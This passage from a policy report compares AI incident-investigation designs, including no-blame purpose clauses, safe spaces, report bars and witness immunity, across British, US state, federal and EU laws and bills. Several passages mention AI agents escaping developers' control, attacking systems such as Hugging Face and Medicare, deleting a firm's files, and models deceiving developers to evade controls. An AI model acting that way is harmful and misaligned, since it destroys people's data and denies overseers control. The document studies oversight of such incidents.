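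The data allowed the claimants' experts to reconstruct what the car had detected. They argued that Autopilot had neither warned McGee nor braked, and that Tesla should not have let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

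The jury gave the families a finding of fault, which a no-blame board never would, and divided responsibility precisely. But the verdict took more than six years and depended on a hacker recovering evidence the company said it didn't have. A duty to keep such data and tell claimants where it is would have saved much of that time.

Whether anyone can repeat this depends on how much a lawyer can expect to earn from the case. Suppose Reyes's lawyer would take a third of a $300,000 award and has to spend $90,000 on proving what caused the damage, which the lawyer recovers only by winning. With an even chance of success, the lawyer makes $5,000 on average, before counting the time spent on the case. Few lawyers would accept that. Lawyers will usually take a case involving a death or a crippling injury, but a thousand people with Reyes's losses may not find one unless they can sue together.

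An AI statute could reduce this problem by letting a regulator seek compensation for everyone an incident harmed, as California has asked to do in its suit against OpenAI. It could also pause the filing deadline for private claims until the board publishes its factual report. Many American claims expire after two or three years, and a claimant who waits for the board's evidence should not lose the right to use it.

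### Telling harmed people what happened

Patients' groups in England had a different complaint about the health safe space. Action against Medical Accidents, a charity that supports people harmed by health care, feared that investigators might learn something about a patient's treatment that the patient or family would never hear. An early draft of the law would also have let some hospitals run their own safe-space investigations. A parliamentary committee opposed this in 2018, and the final Act left it out.

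The fear about hospitals was justified, because a hospital could have used the safe space to withhold what it already knew. A safe space for the national investigator is less of a problem, because hospitals have a separate duty of candour. Since 2014, NHS bodies in England have had to tell patients when treatment has caused significant harm, give them a truthful account and apologise. Under English law, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence.

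England's health investigators used a different approach for some individual cases. From 2018 they investigated certain deaths and serious brain injuries around childbirth, without a safe space, and gave their reports to the families. This division is sensible because a family asking why their baby died needs an answer about that baby, while an inquiry into a problem across many hospitals can protect its witnesses without denying any one family an explanation.

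An AI statute could borrow the duty of candour almost unchanged. The developer would have to tell Reyes which agent deleted her files, when it happened, what the developer knows about why, and where it keeps the logs. The duty would apply whether or not the board was investigating, and the developer could not refuse on the ground that it had told the board the same things in confidence.

The board also needs staff whose job is to talk to the people harmed. After a major American air crash, the NTSB must brief families before it briefs the public and let them attend its hearings. Lawyers may not approach families uninvited for 45 days. AI incidents may harm thousands of people who don't know about each other, so a board would need a register that anyone affected could join, and might hold its briefings online. At the first briefing, the board should explain that it will not decide who was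 at fault, and say which bodies can decide that and when claims expire. Otherwise, families who learn this only from the final report will have good reason to feel misled.

Early briefings are risky because first accounts are often wrong. The board can reduce this risk by giving only facts it has confirmed from logs or physical evidence and saying plainly what it does not yet know.

### Where a just culture draws the line

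The EU's aviation reporting law withholds just-culture protection for wilful misconduct and for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

James Reason recommended judging borderline cases by whether a similarly qualified person in the same position would probably have done the same. If most engineers on a team skipped a check when the schedule was tight, punishing the one on duty would be unfair and would not stop the next one from skipping it. The case against an engineer is much stronger if everybody else ran the check and he ignored two warnings.

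People apply the test more harshly after a disaster. If two engineers skip the same check and one engineer's agent then destroys a thousand firms' records, both have behaved equally badly, but that engineer will find it much harder to persuade anyone that the mistake was honest. The decision-maker should therefore see how often other staff skipped the check without consequences, which the board can include in its factual report.

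Regulators and courts, not the board, should decide who was grossly negligent, using their own evidence. If the board called somebody grossly negligent, it would be finding fault, however carefully it worded the report, and witnesses would soon treat every interview as a disciplinary hearing.

The just-culture line between ordinary carelessness and gross negligence should not decide whether a company is liable. A developer that was merely careless should still compensate Reyes, just as an airline has to compensate passengers after its pilot makes an honest mistake. A statute that excused companies from everything short of gross negligence would leave Reyes to bear the losses from the developer's carelessness, and it would not obviously make engineers more candid if they were already protected themselves.

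### When the board suspects a crime

A board will occasionally find logs suggesting that somebody meant to cause harm, or destroyed evidence afterwards. It should send those logs to prosecutors without announcing it, subject to the limits on witnesses' statements. Announcing that it had referred a named engineer to the police would amount to an accusation, which the board has promised not to make.

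Secrecy at that stage is acceptable only if the public eventually gets an answer. The statute could require the prosecutor to say, within 180 days of the factual report, whether anyone will face charges or the inquiry is continuing. A prosecutor who decides not to bring charges should publish the reasons and offer to meet the people harmed. After Herzberg's death, the county attorney cleared Uber of criminal liability in a letter that explained very little, and families of the Boeing crash victims learned of the 2021 agreement only after the Justice Department had made it. The same deadline should apply to regulators considering civil penalties.

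## How existing laws and bills on AI divide these functions

Britain has passed a law providing for investigators who examine incidents involving AI that drives cars without assigning blame. In the second half of 2026, members of the US Congress introduced several bills that would give a new board or an existing department duties after serious AI incidents. Most other AI laws that deal with incidents only require companies to report them.

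Five tests help to compare these texts:

- Does a purpose clause rule out blame and liability?
- Do the investigators work outside the body that regulates the industry?
- Does a report bar keep their findings out of lawsuits?
- Does the law protect what witnesses tell them?
- Does it limit what they can pass to regulators and prosecutors?

### Britain's inspectors of automated vehicles

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* governs self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. From section 60 onwards, it requires the Secretary of State (in practice, the transport secretary) to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving these vehicles.

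Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but ministers have to bring most of it into force by regulations. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Until then, the inspectors would have no authorised vehicles to investigate, even if the sections on inspectors came into force earlier. The clauses are useful as a model, but there are no results yet to judge them by.

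Under section 61, the inspectors' main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles. Establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose". Section 62 repeats this limit for each investigation, so the Act passes the first test.

The inspectors may investigate any incident that causes damage or could have done so. They may also investigate an event away from the road, such as a fault in a depot, if it could lead to an incident on the road. However, the vehicle must be authorised or have previously been authorised. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was a test vehicle with a safety driver, and a similar car on trial in Britain would probably have no authorisation. An AI statute that covered only released models would have the same gap, and could miss incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test.

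Ministers could also make regulations that exclude a whole category of incidents, such as those that follow a software update, though they cannot use this power to stop a single embarrassing inquiry.

#### Powers over people, premises and police

An inspector can require anyone to hand over information or to leave something untouched. The inspector can also search premises with a warrant, or without one if waiting would undermine the investigation. The inspector can seize things only if copying them would not be enough, and a company can ask for copies of most documents the inspector takes. These rules should prevent the problem in the Halifax case, where the Canadian board had the only copy of the cockpit recording.

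The search power lets an inspector operate a computer on the premises and record any information "accessible by means of" it. That wording probably covers logs on a foreign server if staff in the British office can open them, which would help an AI board investigate a developer based in California.

Ministers can also make regulations requiring companies to send inspectors data, such as a manufacturer's crash data, without being asked. The family of Naibel Benavides Leon needed a hacker to find comparable data from a Tesla.

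Anyone who obstructs an inspector, ignores a demand without a reasonable excuse or knowingly gives a false answer can go to prison for up to two years. But these sections provide no use immunity, and no express right to withhold incriminating answers like the one in HSSIB's law. An engineer afraid of prosecution could argue that the fear was a reasonable excuse, or rely on the common-law privilege against self-incrimination, but would have to refuse to answer before knowing whether a court would accept either argument.

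Section 67 gives the inspectors unusual priority over the police. They can demand evidence that the police hold, enter a place where officers are working, and interview a witness first, even if the police suspect that witness of a crime. If the Herzberg crash had happened in Britain, an inspector could have interviewed Rafaela Vasquez before the police did and then required them to share her phone's streaming records. Ministers can restrict these powers by regulations, and will probably want to for suspected murders or terrorist attacks.

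Protection for witnesses matters more when an inspector questions a suspect before the police do, because the police will want to know what the suspect said.

#### Reports and disclosure

Under section 68, a report may contain a finding "from which blame or liability could be inferred", but may not include an opinion on either. An inspector could therefore write that an engineer had switched off a warning at 9.40 p.m. and that the warning would have prevented the crash, but not that the engineer was careless. This handles the overlap between cause and fault sensibly, and an AI statute could copy it almost word for word.

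The inspectors send their findings to the Secretary of State. The Act does not require anyone to publish them, although ministers may make regulations on publication, deadlines, recommendations and comments on drafts. The inspectors have their own power to publish information about investigations, but ministers can limit how they use it.

The Act also lets ministers decide by regulation whether courts can admit the report as evidence. If they make no such regulations, a court would probably follow *Rogers v Hoyle* and admit the report's technical conclusions as expert opinion.

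The same is partly true of the safe space. Section 73 makes it an offence for an inspector to disclose information from an investigation or use it for another purpose, with a maximum sentence of two years. The offence also covers people who get the information from an inspector, directly or indirectly, unless the inspector has published it. The offence does not apply to a company's original records, so someone suing the company could still demand them.

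It is a defence that the person who supplied the information consented, or that the recipient had already lawfully received it. The consent defence would suit a case like Shoreham, where the pilot wanted the coroner to have the cockpit film. HSSIB's exception is wider, ending protection for anything already lawfully public.

The main weakness is an exception for disclosure authorised by "any other enactment". If another statute lets the police or a regulator demand documents, they might be able to use it to get an interview record from the inspector. Ministers can override such powers by regulations, whereas HSSIB's Act itself blocks most of them. An engineer asked to give an interview would have to find out which regulations ministers had made and consider whether they might later change them.

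#### Who employs the inspectors

The inspectors must be civil servants. The Secretary of State sets their terms, authorises the vehicles and can fine the companies responsible for them. If the department had authorised a car with dangerous software, the inspectors would have to report that mistake to the minister responsible for it, who would also have considerable control over whether the public saw the report.

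Britain's air accident investigators also belong to the Department for Transport, but a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates the airlines. For automated vehicles, the same minister is responsible for both investigation and regulation.

Ministers may also make regulations letting them recover the cost of an investigation from other people. They should use that power carefully, because charging only companies whose products had caused a crash would look very much like fining them.

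### Senator Markey's board

Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, is the closest American proposal to an NTSB for AI. Johnson describes a five-member board with the same term length, Senate approval requirement and party limit as the NTSB. The board could issue subpoenas, and its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital evidence specialists.

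The bill would have the board work "independently from regulatory review and enforcement actions without assigning legal fault or liability". The second half is a no-blame clause, but it is slightly narrower than aviation's, which rules out blame as well as liability. A board that may not assign "legal fault" could still blame a company's managers in its report, since that isn't a legal finding.

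The first half is less clear. It might mean only that the board need not wait for a regulator to finish, or that no regulator can direct the board's work. The quoted words don't bar the board from giving a witness's interview to the Federal Trade Commission, though a witness would want them to. A separate clause should settle whether the board can share interviews this way.

The board would also coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce. Borrowing the Commerce Department's laboratories and specialists would be harmless, but the department has also become something of an AI regulator. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports Lieu as saying that the department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If one of those restrictions had contributed to an incident,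 the board would need to be able to say so without the secretary's approval. It is a good sign that the bill includes gaps in federal oversight among the subjects the board would investigate.

#### Which incidents it would cover

The board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also study "narrowly averted" unauthorised attacks and weaknesses in the AI supply chain.

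Hugging Face is a private company, so the July attack might qualify only if the board treated the platform as critical infrastructure or as part of the AI supply chain. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal affected the Australian government, not the US government. Dana Reyes's loss of her clients' files would almost certainly fall outside the bill unless the same agent had also attacked a more important target.

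A board with limited staff needs some threshold, but a list of protected systems is a poor guide to which incidents the board can learn the most from, because an agent that breaks into a florist's website could later break into an electricity company's. It would be better to let the board also investigate any incident that involved an agent escaping its developer's control and might reveal a serious risk elsewhere.

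#### The missing answers on evidence

Johnson's article mentions neither a report bar nor a safe space, so it is unknown whether the bill contains them. If it does not, existing American law would determine the consequences.

Without a report bar, the Federal Rules of Evidence would let a court in a civil case admit factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the findings seemed untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), which concerned a Navy training plane crash, the Supreme Court held that such findings can include the investigator's conclusions and opinions. A claimant could then quote the board's finding of cause to a jury. The clause against assigning liability would not prevent this, since a finding of cause doesn't assign liability.

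Without a safe space, a journalist or a claimant's lawyer could request interview records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's exemptions include personal privacy, trade secrets and officials' internal advice, but an engineer could not be confident that they would cover everything he had said.

A subpoena would not make a witness answer questions that might incriminate him. An existing federal statute lets listed agencies, including the NTSB, compel such answers in return for use immunity, with the Attorney General's approval. A new independent board would not be on the list, so Congress would have to add it or write a separate immunity clause. Congress should probably also give the Attorney General a short deadline to object. Otherwise, prosecutors could delay the board's most important interviews by not replying.

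#### The November bill

A bipartisan bill to create a review board followed in November, during a series of technology outages, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for federal AI agents and closer coordination between technology companies and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The review board proposal has support from both parties, which gives it a better chance of passing than Markey's Democratic bill. But a review board can be much weaker than an investigation board, as the Cyber Safety Review Board was. Anyone assessing the November bill should therefore first check who can dismiss the board's members and whether the board can demand evidence, and then read the purpose clause.

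### Bodies that would have several jobs

#### Senator Warner's AI Risk Board

On 21 July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, whose name might suggest that it would investigate accidents. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack the same day. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for the bill.

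Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), the board would work out how to test whether a model is good at dangerous tasks and recommend security practices to developers. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Five federal officials would choose its government members, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some of them affiliated with AI developers. Members would have to disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that directly benefited them or their employers.

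These arrangements are reasonable for a body that writes technical advice, but they would be poor for judging why an incident happened, because the board's own advice might have caused it.

The bill comes closest to providing for investigation with a public database of incidents, which NIST's director would run. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could voluntarily report incidents. The director would decide whether each incident belonged in the database and identify its "causal factors", which might be the AI system itself or how people deployed, operated or misused it.

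The database clauses give the director no power to demand logs. If a researcher reported that an agent had deleted a small firm's files and the developer sent nothing, the director would have to choose a cause based only on the researcher's account. Hundreds of reports might still reveal useful patterns, such as a fault common to several coding tools, but the database would seldom contain enough information to explain a single complicated incident.

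The database clauses would give limited protection to people who report. NIST could not release their reports under freedom of information laws, and submitting a report would not waive legal privilege. Published entries would have to hide the identity of those affected unless they agreed to be named. These rules would mainly keep reports from the public. The clauses would not stop NIST from passing a report to prosecutors, or stop a claimant from using a copy obtained from the company.

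NIST's director would also have an enforcement role. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. If the director found that a developer had not done so, the director would have to notify the Attorney General, who would give the developer seven days to correct the violation before starting a case. The fine would be at least $100,000 a day.

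This duty concerns early access, so most voluntary incident reports would have nothing to do with it. But a report could easily mention when a company released a model and who had seen it beforehand. A sentence forbidding the director to use voluntary reports for enforcement would remove the problem and barely weaken enforcement, since the NSA would already know whether it had received access.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

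Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after Warner's bill. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The department could also impose milder measures, such as slowing the model down or limiting who could use it.

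According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to report certain incidents to the department and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights and activity data. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

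One department would therefore receive the company's account of an incident, decide whether to order the company to stop business, and enforce that order. This makes sense while a model is still causing harm, because an official who has to stop an attack within the hour cannot wait for another agency to pass on the facts.

It is less suitable for learning about past mistakes. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from its models, or about $55 million a day, and fears a two-day shutdown, which would cost $110 million. If it reported 29 days late, as long as OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and paid the maximum ordinary penalty of $2 million a day, it would pay $58 million.

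If the incident has a 20% chance of coming out anyway and leading to the shutdown, concealment costs an average of 0.2 × (110 + 58) = $33.6 million. Reporting is cheaper only if it carries less than about a 31% chance of a shutdown. For a near miss with a 2% chance of coming out, that threshold falls to about 3%. These numbers are invented and the bill might not penalise late reports this way, but heavy fines don't guarantee that companies will report incidents openly when the person receiving the report can close the business.

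Congress could divide the report in two. The department would get a short emergency notice stating what had happened, whether it was continuing and how to stop it. A separate board would get the full explanation and interview the staff.

The duty to preserve model weights and activity data is the bill's most valuable contribution to investigation. It would help any investigator, including one that Congress created later. But the bill's thresholds would exempt smaller developers, whose agents can delete Reyes's files just as thoroughly.

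Moran has introduced another bill under which developers of the most advanced models would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer might have to report the same escaped agent to two departments while trying to stop it. A single reporting address, with a rule on what each department may see, would be simpler.

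### Laws that only require reports

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain safety incidents. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) argues that these laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep.

This is a serious gap. A developer could report that its agent escaped through an open network route and that the route is now closed, then delete the test system. This may satisfy the reporting duty, but the state may have nothing left to test if it later wants to know whether the agent would have found another way out.

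#### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, as the legislature passed it in 2025, requires developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which may reach $1 million per violation.

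The law separates reporting from enforcement only in part. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and cannot fine the company, but it may pass the reports to other state agencies. Although the reports are exempt from public records requests, the law does not prevent their use in building a penalty case. The office also has no duty to find out why the incident happened.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control over a model only when this causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into a hundred companies without injuring anyone, the incident would be reportable only under another part of the definition, such as the one on models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

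New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office announced that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The Attorney General can sue companies that make false statements or fail to report, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Department of Financial Services is a regulator, mainly of banks and insurers, so developers would have little reason to regard the new office as a no-blame investigator.

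LaRoche reports that the Illinois law, the newest of the three, requires an independent audit every year. The other two laws don't. An auditor might notice a way for an agent to escape before an agent used it, which is better than investigating afterwards. But an annual audit mainly checks a company's general practices. If an agent escaped in February and the auditors arrived in November, much of the evidence could be gone and the engineers might have forgotten what happened.

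#### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 applies to AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as some used in medicine, hiring and critical infrastructure. Their providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. These authorities are national regulators that check whether products are safe and legal. Providers normally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days if somebody has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

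Article 73 of the EU AI Act is clearer than the American state laws about who investigates after an incident is reported. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, while cooperating with the authorities. It must inform them before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule gives outsiders a chance to examine the system as it was when it failed, but it may complicate urgent repairs.

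The weakness is that the company investigates itself and has to report any embarrassing cause it finds to the body most likely to act against it, a regulator that can order it to withdraw the product. In some countries the regulator can also fine the company, while others leave fines to the courts.

The rules for the largest general-purpose models, which are more relevant to companies like OpenAI, combine the two jobs even more directly. Article 55 requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can also fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

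The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has proposed that the EU separate these functions, so that the body receiving incident reports does not also penalise companies. The proposal fits European practice in aviation, where a 2010 regulation requires accident investigators to be independent of the aviation authorities.

Separating investigation from enforcement would be harder to arrange for AI. If each of the 27 EU member states set up its own investigator, most would have very few cases and struggle to hire people who understood the largest models. A single European investigator could build up experience across cases, and national authorities could lend it staff who know the local hospitals or power companies. Market surveillance authorities would still need immediate notice of a dangerous product, but they could take it off the market without the engineers' explanations.

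Sending the reports to a new body would also achieve little if it could forward them all to the old one, as California allows. The EU would need to set explicit limits on forwarding and give the new body its own investigators.

### Separation on paper

The table applies the five tests to each law and bill. A dash means the relevant clauses contain no such rule, and "unknown" marks a point to check against the full text.

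| Law or bill | No-blame purpose | Separate from the regulator | Report bar | Protected testimony | Limits on passing evidence to enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act | Yes | No, the same minister controls both | Left to regulations | Partly, through the disclosure offence | Partly, but other statutes may override them |
| Markey's bill | Yes | Yes, though the board coordinates with Commerce | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
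| November review board bill | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Warner's bill | — | No, NIST also refers breaches | — | Voluntary reports only, and only from publication | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unknown | No, Homeland Security does both | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| California's SB 53 | — | Different offices, but no investigator | — | — | — |
| New York's RAISE Act | — | No separate investigator | — | — | Unknown |
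| Illinois's SB 315 | — | No separate investigator | — | — | Unknown |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | — | No | — | — | — |

California has separate offices for receiving reports and prosecuting, but the separation has almost no practical effect because reports can move freely from the first office to the second. Warner's bill, the Kill Switch Act and Article 73 clearly give one body several jobs, so a company at least knows where its report is going.

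The Automated Vehicles Act's ban on assigning blame is as clear as aviation law's, and its disclosure offence is a serious protection. But an inspector's independence, the secrecy of an interview and the use of the report in court all depend heavily on one minister. Regulations could solve much of this before the first authorised car is on the road by requiring publication within a fixed time, keeping the final report out of damages claims and stopping other agencies from demanding interviews. Moving the inspectors out of the minister's control would take another Act.

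Markey's bill would create the most independent of the bodies discussed here whose structure is known. If the bill lacks the protections that Johnson's article doesn't mention, Congress could add them without changing the board's structure. The most urgent would be use immunity and a rule against sharing compelled interviews with enforcers, because witnesses will need to know about both before the first interview.

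The easiest improvement to the state laws would be a duty to preserve logs, model versions and test systems after a reportable incident. A state may not want to pay for its own investigators, and Congress may take years to create a board. If the evidence is preserved, either the state or the board can investigate later.
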